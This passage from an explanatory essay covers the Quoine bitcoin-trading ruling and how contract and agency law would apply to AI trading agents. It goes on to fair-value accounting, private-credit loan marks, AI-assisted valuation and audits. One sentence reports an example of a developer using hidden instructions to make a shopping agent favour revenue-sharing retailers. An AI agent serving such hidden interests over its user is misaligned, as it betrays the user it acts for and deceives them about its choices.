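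Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine replied that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they had happened.

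The majority therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and had thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. So the trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its own contract by cancelling them.

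One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Boonen himself had suspected a fault, and the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept the risk of every obvious malfunction. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so a court shouldn't give them one afterwards.

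The case also raised the question of who owned the bitcoin in B2C2's account. The trial judge had found that Quoine held it on trust, which would have made B2C2 the true owner even while Quoine controlled it. The appeal court disagreed, and left open whether anyone can hold bitcoin on trust at all. Whether customers have a trust matters most when an exchange fails, because without one they may have to share what is left with its other creditors, much as the diamond dealers lost their stones to a bankrupt dealer's creditors.

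### When nobody chose the price

The majority could ask what Boonen knew because he had typed in the fallback price himself and his program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody types prices into an agent built on a large language model. Suppose such an agent offers ether at 10 bitcoin, and a faulty program accepts. The company that trained the model doesn't know about the exchange, and the agent's owner only told it to get a good price. Neither knew of any mistake, so the sale would nearly always stand on the majority's test. Owners might even profit from knowing little about their agents, although the court noted that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

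Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents because it doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the price. An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law is similar. It prevents a trader from relying on what the other side's system did if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the trader knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it. But the parties can agree otherwise, and Quoine's term on irreversible orders might have counted as such an agreement.

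Trades are also harder to undo when the goods are resold quickly. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin, on nine exchanges, before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance accepted that a court might refuse to undo a trade if that would harm an innocent later buyer. If AI agents resell within seconds, there may often be such a buyer.

### Who should bear the loss

Suppose the bicycle firm's purchasing agent saves it $50,000 a year, but has a 1% chance each year of signing a contract that leaves $10 million owing. The expected cost is $100,000 a year. For $20,000 a year, the agent's developer could test it well enough to reduce the chance to 0.1% and the expected cost to $10,000. The agent is worth using only if it is tested. Whether the firm pays for the tests depends on who bears the loss.

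Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. The firm would then bear the full $100,000, so it would pay for testing or give up the agent. But if it couldn't tell a tested agent from an untested one, it might, like Akerlof's used-car buyers, give up one that was worth having. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even the strict rules on defective products now have exceptions for unforeseeable uses. Courts would probably make similar exceptions for the owners of AI agents, leaving somebody else to bear the loss.

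Ordinary agency law already has such a limit. A human agent's deals bind the employer only if they fall within the authority the employer gave the agent, or seemed to give. This rule works well for an instruction to buy up to 50 tonnes of steel, but badly for "go make $1 million", the sort of instruction Hadfield and Koh expect owners to give. After an instruction that vague, the bicycle firm could keep the contracts that turned out well and deny that the agent had authority to sign the others. If courts agreed, the expected $100,000 would fall on the firm's suppliers, who can't see the agent's instructions or test its software. Suppliers would then charge agents more or refuse to deal with them.

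Agency law also relies on duties that a program can't owe. A human agent who exceeds their authority usually has to compensate the other side, but a program has no money of its own. A human agent must also be loyal to the employer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who uses instructions the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

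Hadfield and Koh's other main possibility is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, that could sue, be sued and lose its own assets in court. If the bicycle firm puts $100,000 into the agent's account, the firm can lose no more than that. Its expected loss falls to $1,000 a year, so it keeps the untested agent and is $49,000 better off. The agent's trading partners bear an expected loss of $99,000. Testing would pay only if the agent had at least $2.2 million of its own, because cutting the chance of losing that sum by 0.9 percentage points is worth about $20,000. Legislators could require an agent to hold that much or to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to insist on testing.

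Limited companies create the same problem today. A firm could also get round a registration rule by registering its agents to a subsidiary with almost no money. So personhood adds little unless someone checks the agent's assets, and registration with such checks would probably work about as well. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licensing agents for work such as law or finance, much as governments license human professionals. Licensing would test agents before they start work, instead of relying on a lawsuit after a loss.

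### Why a name has to lead to an owner

None of these rules helps a victim who can't find out whose agent signed the contract. Traders who punish cheats by refusing to deal with them also need to know whose agent it was. Suppose a firm runs 20 copies of a selling agent under different names. Each name's future trade is worth $30,000, and one fraud brings in $10,000. If a marketplace bans the copy that cheated and its customers go to a rival, the firm loses more than it gained. But if they go to the other 19 copies, the firm loses almost nothing. The copies can also buy from one another and leave hundreds of good reviews. To deter the fraud, the marketplace has to ban the firm itself, which puts $600,000 of trade at risk. It can do that only if it knows which agents belong to the firm.

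A good record can also mislead buyers even if nobody has falsified it. An owner could replace the model behind an agent but keep the agent's name, so the record would describe software no longer in use. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that agents might sell their records to one another, which could mislead buyers in the same way.

### What exists by late 2026

Developers have built several of the parts that agents would need to trade on their own. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes Google's Agent2Agent, an open standard that lets agents discover each other's abilities and coordinate tasks. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase's x402 system lets agents pay for data or services over the web in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries that record agents' identities and reputations on a public ledger. There are also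 proposals for "Know Your Agent" checks, named after banks' identity checks on customers. Gong doesn't think these parts yet form a coherent system, and assumes that a person or institution will remain legally responsible for each agent.

Before a bank can trade with an AI agent, it has to identify the customer behind the agent and settle who is liable. In decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on public ledgers handle trading and lending, software can trade from an address without these checks. Gong therefore expects most early experiments to happen in DeFi, but doesn't claim that it is safer. A victim of fraud there might not know whom to sue, even with every payment visible on the ledger.

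Lawmakers and courts have settled much less. The trade publication Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* reports that no country has enacted a single comprehensive statute on AI agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, worries that agents can move money through digital wallets without becoming legally responsible for what they do. Baker McKenzie describe a California law, enacted in 2025, that limits the ability of people who developed, modified or used an AI system to argue in their defence that it acted autonomously. But a victim still has to show which of these people should pay.

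The most relevant recent American ruling concerns hacking, not contracts. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected website is responsible, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), a report on the payments news site PYMNTS. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that the agent can't break hacking law but its user might. This fits the idea that agents are tools, but it doesn't show how a court would treat a contract the user never wanted. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS also reported, expect courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent had authorised what it did.

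Businesses can settle some of this in their own contracts, though the terms bind only the firms that agree to them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this purpose, but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

### Whether the law is keeping up

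Existing rules usually hold someone responsible, so the harder question is whether victims can find that person and collect. Researchers could compare claims over contracts that agents made with similar claims over contracts that people made. If victims recovered their money in 80% of the human cases but only 40% of the agent cases, and the difference came from owners who couldn't be traced or had no assets, the law would be protecting victims less well when agents make the contracts.

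People who expect the institutions to survive predict that traders will demand identity for their own protection, and prices would also help test this. The prediction would hold if sellers charged unidentified agents more or refused to deal with them. It would look wrong if unidentified agents got the same terms as everyone else and handled a growing share of trade.

The clearest evidence about contract law would come from a dispute like Quoine's in which a language model had chosen the price. The court might find a test that other judges and traders could apply without knowing what anyone was thinking. Or judges might keep looking for a programmer who intended the price, and so apply a rule made for a different kind of software.

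## Whether reported asset values can still be checked

Everyone in the Quoine case could see that 10 bitcoin was a bad price for ether, because other exchanges were quoting about 0.04. A loan to a mid-sized software company usually has no outside quotes to compare against. The lender may hold it until the borrower repays, without anyone else ever bidding for it. Yet a fund that owns the loan has to report a value for it, usually every quarter, and many funds let investors buy and sell shares at prices that depend on those values. If the values are wrong, some investors lose money to others without knowing it.

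Accounting standards limit how freely a fund can choose the asset values it reports. AI could produce these values faster and with less bias in the fund's favor, or it could leave outsiders unable to retrace how they were calculated. Outsiders have found the values hard to check even when people did the valuing.

### Three kinds of evidence for a price

The American accounting standard ASC 820 defines fair value as the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants on the reporting date. *Valuation governance for private credit assets* (2026), from the American fund trade body ICI, notes that this is an exit price. It isn't set by what the owner originally paid or by what a desperate seller would accept. The international standard, IFRS 13, is very similar because the American and international boards worked to "substantially converge" their rules (EY, 2023).

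Both standards sort the evidence for a value into three levels:

- Level 1 is a quoted price for an identical asset in an active market, such as a share price on a stock exchange.
- Level 2 is other evidence that outsiders can observe, such as the price of a similar bond or current interest rates.
- Level 3 is evidence that nobody outside can observe, such as the owner's own estimate of the return a buyer would demand on one particular loan.

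An asset takes the level of the least observable input that makes a significant difference to its value. A fund may value a loan using published interest rates and one important guess about the borrower, and the guess puts the loan in Level 3. This is mark-to-model, which means reporting a model's value because no market price is available. Some Level 2 values also come from models, but an outsider can look up the inputs that matter.

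Suppose a fund lends 100 for five years at 10% interest. The value of the loan is what its future payments are worth today at some discount rate *r*, the yearly return a buyer would demand:

10/(1 + *r*) + 10/(1 + *r*)² + 10/(1 + *r*)³ + 10/(1 + *r*)⁴ + 110/(1 + *r*)⁵

At a rate of 10% this comes to 100, the amount the fund lent. Accountants use that starting point to calibrate the model, and Journal of Accountancy's *Fair value considerations for private credit providers and their investors* explains that they must then update it with market data. If returns on similar traded loans soon rise by two percentage points, a valuer might use 12% and get 92.8. Another valuer who thinks the borrower has also become riskier might use 14% and get 86.3. Both have followed the standard honestly, but their values differ by more than six points.

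Borrowing makes the percentage difference bigger for the fund's investors. If the fund borrowed 50 of the 100 it lent, one valuer would put the investors' share at 42.8 and the other at 36.3, a gap of about 15%.

### Enron and the crisis of 2008

The energy company Enron is best known for hiding debts in off-balance-sheet entities, but it could also inflate its profits just by making optimistic forecasts. From 1992, American regulators let it report its gas contracts at fair value. Suppose Enron expected a contract to earn $10 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 10%, those earnings are worth about $85 million today, and Enron could report the whole amount as profit when it signed. Few such contracts were traded, so the profit depended heavily on Enron's own forecasts of energy prices. Enron later reported more than $110 million in profit from a plan to deliver films over the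 internet with the video rental chain Blockbuster, though the venture hardly got beyond a trial.

Standard setters introduced the three levels in 2006, and within two years critics were complaining that fair values were too low. Banks held mortgage securities that almost nobody wanted to buy. The critics said banks had to value these securities at the prices from a few panicked sales, which made the banks look weaker and forced them to sell too, pushing prices down further.

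The economists Guillaume Plantin, Haresh Sapra and Hyun Song Shin had modelled this spiral in a 2008 paper. In a simplified version, ten banks each hold a security that will pay 100 if they wait. Each sale lowers the price by 3, and the managers care about what they report this quarter. If nobody else sells, a bank reports 100 if it holds and gets 97 if it sells, so holding is better. But if the other nine sell, a bank that holds has to report 73. If it sells too, it gets between 70 and 97 depending on its place in the queue, or 83.5 on average. So each manager sells if he expects the others to, even though the security is still worth 100 to anyone who waits.

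Reporting the original cost would stop this spiral, but a bank could then keep reporting 100 for a security that had become worth 60, or sell a good investment just to show the gain. Plantin and his co-authors therefore presented a trade-off, in which fair value does most damage when assets are long-lived, hard to sell and among the first debts a borrower must repay, as most loans are.

In a 2010 paper, Christian Laux and Christian Leuz found little evidence that fair value accounting had caused the fire sales. American banks carried most of their loans at cost, so falling market prices didn't directly affect the reported values of those loans. Supervisors ignored many of the losses on securities when they calculated banks' capital, and banks could move an asset to Level 3 when it was no longer actively traded. Laux and Leuz also found little sign of excessive write-downs. If anything, banks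 seemed to have overvalued their assets.

The model shows that a spiral is possible, but the evidence suggests that accounting played a small part in the 2008 crisis. One reason is that banks could use Level 3 to avoid reporting panic prices. A bank can also use it simply to delay reporting a loss.

### What managers do with their freedom

Investors seem to know this. Chang Joon Song, Wayne Thomas and Han Yi studied American banks' reports from 2008 and found that share prices reflected Level 3 values less closely than Level 1 and Level 2 values. Investors put more weight on Level 3 values at banks with strong governance.

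Managers can also use their freedom to report things that outsiders don't know. In a 2013 study, Jennifer Altamuro and Haiwen Zhang compared values for mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a firm to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. Values based on managers' own inputs predicted later cash flows better than values based on market inputs.

How managers use this freedom depends partly on what they stand to gain. In a 2013 study, Tim Jenkinson, Miguel Sousa and Rüdiger Stucke examined the private equity funds, which buy whole companies, in the portfolio of California's public pension fund. On average, the funds' reported values were about a third below the cash they later paid out, so the valuations were usually cautious. But the values rose while managers were raising money for their next fund, and gradually fell back afterwards. A lender's managers are more constantly tempted to overstate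 values, because their fees often depend on the stated value of the loans.

### One borrower at 77 and at 91

Private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, is the largest current test. *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, points out that most of these funds don't have to publish what they hold. The exceptions are business development companies (BDCs), registered American funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized firms and list their loans in quarterly filings. Several BDCs often hold the same loan, so anyone can compare their "marks", the values they put on it.

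Bloomberg's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* (2025) describes an extreme case. A fund run by Apollo valued its loan to the software company Medallia at 77 cents on the dollar, while a fund that KKR helped manage valued it at 91. For the five-year loan in the example, those valuations would mean discount rates of about 17% and 12.5%. Bloomberg added that large gaps were still rare.

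The rating agency KBRA, in *Private Credit* (2024), found minimal variance among BDCs in how they valued identical assets, but a 2026 comparison of widely held loans to struggling borrowers by the data company Octus found gaps of up to about 40 points between the highest and lowest marks. Both findings can be right, because valuers have little to disagree about while a borrower is paying on time. They disagree most when a borrower is in trouble, which is when investors most need to know the value.

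Everyone who publishes such figures has a stake in them. Rating agencies earn fees from the companies they rate, Octus sells data to people who worry about marks, and PIMCO is an asset manager that competes for the same investors' money. PIMCO's *Daily pricing is not daily liquidity* says that marks on one loan can be five or even ten points apart because managers use different inputs and don't have to trade at the prices they state.

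Some reported values look hard to defend. *Warning*, a blog post by Dubitsky, lists ten loans at six BDCs that the funds valued at 100% of face value even though the borrower had defaulted on another loan. Such a value can still be right. If a company worth 60 owes 40 to a lender who gets paid first and 50 to one who gets paid second, it will default on the second loan but could still repay the first in full.

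*Valuation Discipline in Private Credit* (Jang and Kim, 2025) provides the best evidence on why marks differ. It matches funds' public filings with confidential data from an outside appraiser and finds that some of the disagreement reflects different information. During the pandemic, the lender leading a loan tended to get a higher appraisal than other holders of the same loan. The appraisal methods were the same, but the lead lender had renegotiated terms with the borrower and learned things the others hadn't. A fund with a high mark may therefore know more than its rivals, or it may just be optimistic.

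*Valuation Discipline in Private Credit*, a summary of the study by the investment writer Swedroe, reports that at least 76% of the BDCs in the sample used outside appraisers, and that the lenders of 58% required it. Funds rarely reported values well above the appraisal, except during the pandemic. The appraisers, whom the funds choose and pay, didn't seem to favour long-standing clients.

No law required these lenders to demand appraisals, so the study supports the view that traders will pay for checks that protect them. But appraisals are expensive, and the funds had only about a fifth of their loans appraised each quarter. The data cover mostly larger lenders and end in 2023, so they can't show how well the checks held up in the trouble that followed.

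### First Brands and the rush to leave

Two bankruptcies in September 2025 made investors nervous. Tricolor sold used cars on credit to people with poor credit records, and First Brands made car parts. Prosecutors later charged executives of both with fraud, including pledging the same assets to more than one lender.

Part of the failure was not knowing who owned what, and no discount rate can correct for collateral that belongs to somebody else. Market prices didn't reveal the problem at First Brands either. Some of its loans traded, and buyers were still paying more than 90 cents on the dollar that summer. Houlihan Lokey's *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) warns against blaming any single participant when an outcome surprises the market. The firm sells valuations, so it would benefit if people accepted this, but the point is fair in a case of fraud.

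Investors who doubt a fund's reported asset values have a reason to leave. Suppose a fund has 1,000 shares at a stated value of $100, but its assets are really worth $90 a share. If the owners of 50 shares cash out at $100, they receive $500 too much, and the investors who stay lose about 53 cents a share. Funds usually limit withdrawals to 5% of their value each quarter, so investors who suspect a problem have to queue, and they do best to queue early.

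Investors in a group of unlisted BDCs asked to redeem an average of 10.3% of the shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Private credit roundup*. The highest figure in Octus's data was 40.7% in a single quarter, at a technology fund run by Blue Owl. The pressure may have eased since then. Reuters (2026) reported in September that requests at Blackstone's main private credit fund were still about 10%, but analysts thought many investors were resubmitting requests the fund hadn't fully met.

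Investors who wanted to get out at once had to accept much less than the stated value. According to Murugaboopathy, one firm offered 70 to 85 cents on the dollar for shares in three funds, and BDCs on the stock market traded at about 75 cents. In *Private Credit Is Not on Sale*, the columnist Levine (2026) suggested a rule of thumb, with "no science" behind it, that a typical fund is worth about 80% of what its managers say. By contrast, managers of 44 BDCs that Reuters analysed valued their investments at $92.9 billion in June 2026, about 97.6% of cost.

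These discounts don't prove that the loans are overvalued by as much. If a fund holds loans with a stated value of $200 and owes $100, its shares have a stated value of $100. A price of $75 for those shares would imply that the loans were worth $175, or 12.5% less than stated. That calculation assumes the whole discount comes from doubts about the loans, but shareholders also pay fees, and some need cash quickly. The offers were also small, about $31 million in total, and came from a buyer looking for a bargain.

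Correcting marks quickly has a drawback too, because it can force funds to sell assets. In *Stress Testing Private Credit*, Chernenko and Scharfstein (2025) calculated that if these funds suffered a shock like that of 2008 and marked down their loans without delay, they would have to shed about 14% of their assets. If they couldn't sell loans, about half would break the terms of their own bank loans, although nearly all would recover if the banks were patient. Slow marks might spare funds some forced sales, but anyone who buys shares in the meantime pays too much.

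### The regulator's reminder

On September 28, 2026, two senior officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, issued a statement on valuing private assets. The statement created no new duties, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026). The officials reminded funds to value a loan as a buyer would under current market conditions, and to compare their models' results with any available market evidence. They noted that private credit in registered funds had grown from about $170 billion in 2020 to $270 billion in 2025.

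The officials also asked funds for clearer disclosure, especially of payment-in-kind interest, which a borrower pays by adding it to the debt. After two years, a loan of 100 at 10% has grown to 121. The fund has reported 21 of income but received no cash, and if the borrower can repay only 100, the fund will never collect that income. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, explains that individual investors are exposed to these judgements through interval funds, which buy back shares only at set times. More than half of those funds' assets were in Level 3 at the end of 2025. Two days after the statement, the SEC proposed rules that would open private markets to more individuals.

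The officials also told auditors that fair value estimates are vulnerable to management bias and urged them to stay sceptical, according to the Chinese report *私募信贷赎回压力加剧 美SEC发文敦促机构严查资产估值* (Eastmoney, 2026). *The worry hanging over private credit* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that by October some investors were publicly accusing large managers of inflating their reported asset values.

Regulators can act without knowing the right value. Between March and May 2020, an adviser sold loans to funds it managed at almost their full face value, as it had before the pandemic. BDO's *SEC Enforcement* emphasises that the SEC punished the adviser for its process, because the adviser never asked whether the pandemic had changed what the loans were worth. The adviser repaid the funds about $5 million plus interest, according to McDermott's *SEC action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds*.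 Judging the process is a sensible way to supervise values that nobody can be sure of, but it requires a process that the regulator can follow.

### How funds use AI

Deloitte, an accounting firm that advises funds on valuation, surveyed 95 American fund groups in the summer of 2026. *Private market valuation practices under pressure as AI use surges* (Randall, 2026) reports that 77% had started using AI or increased their use of it in the past year, up from 35% in 2025. Among those using AI, 58% had it draft memos and other valuation documents and 40% used it to extract data from documents, so the 77% figure doesn't mean that AI set their values. Deloitte's *Fair Valuation Pricing Survey, 24th edition* says that fund groups generally see AI as an addition to their existing processes, not a replacement for professional judgement.

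AI could value assets more often and more thoroughly than people do now. Randall reports that 48% of the groups updated their fair values every day using market data, but only 4% reconsidered all their assumptions daily, and 39% did so once a quarter. An AI system could reread every borrower's accounts each morning and appraise all of a fund's loans instead of a fifth. It also wouldn't overlook a clause in a loan agreement through tiredness.

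AI can also help outsiders check reported asset values. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* used a language model to read the credit agreements of 281 BDCs, including the terms on how to value loans. These agreements had long been public, but reading them all by hand would have taken months.

### When every valuer uses the same model

Values could also come from a model that learns from past data how a loan's features relate to its value, without anyone writing the formula. If many funds used the same model, their marks would agree much more closely, but would not necessarily be more accurate. PIMCO's complaint about funds using different inputs would no longer apply, and a gap like the one over Medallia might disappear.

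Suppose ten valuers are each wrong by 5 points in a typical case (technically, their errors have a standard deviation σ of 5). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the ten is typically wrong by only 1.6 points. If the valuers use similar models, their errors have a correlation ρ, and the typical error of the average of *n* valuers becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the valuers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of their average is about 4.5 points, nearly three times what it would be if the errors were independent. The typical gap between any two valuers falls from 7.1 points to 3.2, so an outsider comparing marks would see much closer agreement even though the average had become less accurate.

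Funds might share errors even if they never adopted a learned model. Randall reports that 69% of fund groups already get prices for private credit from an outside provider. If the main providers trained similar models on similar data, most of the industry could make the same mistake. The models would also have few loan sale prices to learn from. A model trained on past marks instead would copy the habits of the people who set them, including any tendency to delay reporting losses.

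In 2021 the property website Zillow was buying thousands of houses and using algorithms to help price them. It found that it had paid more for many of them than it expected to resell them for. It wrote down their value by about $304 million in one quarter and closed its home-buying business. Zillow discovered the mistake within months because it had to resell the houses. A fund that holds loans for five years could go on overvaluing them for much longer.

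### When nobody can retrace the value

The formula for the five-year loan includes a discount rate that an auditor can dispute. If the fund used 12%, the auditor can argue that buyers now want 14%. A learned model might turn several hundred facts about the borrower into a value of 92.8. Anyone can work backwards from 92.8 to a discount rate of 12%, but that doesn't explain why the model produced 92.8.

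Disclosure has the same difficulty. Under ASC 820, public companies have to publish the main inputs they estimated for Level 3 assets, such as the range of discount rates. It isn't clear what useful range a company could publish for a model with several hundred inputs, none of which matters much alone. Many private funds don't have to disclose as much. EisnerAmper's *FASB's Fair Value Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that a 2018 change to the American rules reduced some Level 3 requirements for entities that aren't public.

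Fund managers could let outsiders rerun the valuation model, perhaps with a cryptographic proof that the fund had used the model and data it claimed. But an auditor who reran a faulty model would get the same faulty number. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that verification can make a valuation reproducible but doesn't make the assumptions correct.

A better check is for the auditor to value the loan independently and ask the fund to explain any large difference. Nobody has to understand the model to do this. It works well if the auditor and the fund use different methods and information, but hardly at all if both buy their values from the same provider. So some variety among valuers is worth keeping, even though it produces the disagreements that make investors suspicious today.

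### Comparing marks with later prices

A fund eventually finds out what a loan was worth. S&P Global notes that a private loan will either pay off in full or end in a restructuring or default that returns less. But this can take a long time. Marshi, in *Does private credit and the BDC sector have a valuation problem*, points out that months after First Brands went bankrupt, nobody knew the real value of every First Brands loan.

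Octus's *One in five BDC loans marked below 90 falls into nonaccrual* offers a partial check on the values that funds report for their loans. A loan is in nonaccrual when the fund stops counting its interest as income because it doubts that the borrower will pay. Of the loans marked between 90 and 95% of face value, 13.8% reached that stage within 15 months, compared with 20.2% of those marked below 90%, so lower marks were a sign of greater risk. Octus estimates that lenders have in the past recovered about half of what such borrowers owed. At that rate, the loans marked between 90 and 95% would lose about 7 points on average. Their discount of 5 to 10 points roughly covers that loss, but more of these loans may fail later. Octus also warns that recoveries could be much lower than the market assumes if the same borrowers keep having to restructure their debts.

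Funds also disagree about which borrowers have reached that stage. In early 2026, they reported 2.01% of their debt investments as nonaccrual. Octus got 3.24% by counting every loan to a borrower if any lender had classified a loan to that borrower as nonaccrual. Its figure may be too high, since a borrower can stop paying one lender and keep paying another. But an investor reading one fund's report wouldn't know that another lender had classified a loan to the same borrower as nonaccrual.

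A fuller test would compare each loan's mark a year before it was sold, repaid or restructured with what the lender received, adjusting for how the market moved in between. If a fund marked a loan at 92, similar traded loans then fell by 3 points, and the fund sold it for 85, the mark was about 4 points too high. The test would have to include loans that are still unpaid, because good loans are often repaid early at 100 while bad ones stay on the books. If marks are typically wrong by 10 points, the test would need about 400 independent loans to detect an average bias of one point, and more in a recession, when many borrowers fail for the same reason.

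The same test could compare learned models with human valuers, provided both valued the same loans before anyone knew the outcome. If the models came closer to the final prices in both good and bad years, it would matter less that nobody could retrace their reasoning. But if they did well on average and all missed the same downturn, investors would be worse off than they are with today's valuers, who disagree with one another.

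Few funds keep the records this comparison needs. Randall reports that only 7% of those using AI in valuation log its output or keep an audit trail. When their loans come due in five years, the rest may be unable to tell which values AI helped set.

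## Whether company disclosures and audits still inform when machines write and read them

When no law requires disclosure, companies reveal less about themselves than economists predicted in the early 1980s. The economists argued that companies would reveal almost everything because investors would be suspicious of those that stayed silent. For example, if one fund published a log of how AI helped to value its loans, investors might wonder about the funds that published nothing. The reasons companies still withhold information suggest what may change when software writes company reports and other software reads them.

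### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose five equally common kinds of company are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company can prove its value to investors or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all of them stay silent, investors pay the average, 60, so companies worth 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The silent ones are now worth 40 on average, so companies worth 60 publish too. That lowers the average to 30, and companies worth 40 publish. Only the worst companies are still silent, and investors can work out that they are worth 20. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this "unravelling" argument in 1981.

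Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosing costs a company 15, perhaps because its rivals learn something useful. The company worth 40 would be left with 25 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and fetches 30. If the cost rises to 25, the company worth 60 stays silent as well.

Some companies also have nothing to publish. If half the companies at each value don't know what they are worth, investors will pay about 51 for a silent company, so companies that know they are worth 20 or 40 can gain by staying silent too. Investors may also be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, one player saw a number and could show it to another player or hide it. When the number was hidden, the other player guessed too high on average, so the first player gained by hiding low numbers.

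Disclosure rules deal with much of this by making every company publish the same items in the same form, with penalties for lying.

### Four reports a year or two

American public companies have had to report their results every quarter since 1970. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting them report twice a year instead. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments on the proposal and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found that 99% opposed it. In August the campaign expected the SEC to go ahead anyway.

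People who respond to a campaign aren't a fair sample of investors, but a survey also found that investors mostly wanted quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). The CFA Institute and two other professional bodies warned that less frequent filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Letting companies choose how often to report may also make reporting less standardised, according to Persson (2026) in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*.

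If the unravelling argument were right, the rule would matter little, because good companies would go on reporting quarterly and investors would distrust the rest. Britain tried something close to this in 2014, when it stopped requiring quarterly updates. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that fewer than 10% of British companies had dropped them by the end of 2015. The companies that dropped them lost some analyst coverage and didn't noticeably invest more. But Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that American firms cut investment when they had to report more often between 1950 and 1970, which suggests that frequent reports can make managers short-sighted.

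AI weakens the complaint that quarterly reports cost too much to prepare, since software can do much of the drafting. It does not address the complaint that quarterly reporting makes managers short-sighted, and may strengthen it if software trades whenever results fall slightly short of forecasts.

### What an audit adds

The unravelling argument assumes that companies can't lie. If they could, the company worth 20 would claim to be worth 100, investors would ignore everyone's claims, and all the companies would fetch 60 again. An audit is meant to prevent this. An outside accountant tests the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, one large enough to affect an investor's decision.

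Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some industrial plants to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the plants couldn't choose them, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. They were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely under the new system, and the plants went on to pollute less.

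The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator that inspects financial auditors' work, found that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024 the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms the figure was 20%. The regulator tends to inspect risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

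AI could help most with finding rare frauds. Suppose a company's ledger has a million entries, of which 50 are fraudulent. A random sample of 300 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Software that reads every entry might flag 45 of the 50. But if it also flags 1% of the honest entries, the auditor has about 10,000 flags, and only about one in 220 is a fraud. A second AI system could dismiss most of them, but the audit would then depend on dismissals that nobody has checked.

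Regulators have found little evidence either way. In 2024 the American audit regulator's staff reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, with people responsible for checking its work. In 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported that the country's six largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality. Without measuring this, a firm can't know whether its tools catch more errors than the people they replace.

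More reading would not have exposed some of the worst frauds. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. For years, its auditor had accepted documents about the money without getting direct confirmation from the bank that supposedly held it. AI makes false invoices and bank letters easier to produce, so confirmation from someone outside the company matters more.

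### Writing for machine readers

Software was reading company reports long before language models could summarise them. Automated downloads of American annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many of the programs doing this measured a report's tone by counting its negative words.

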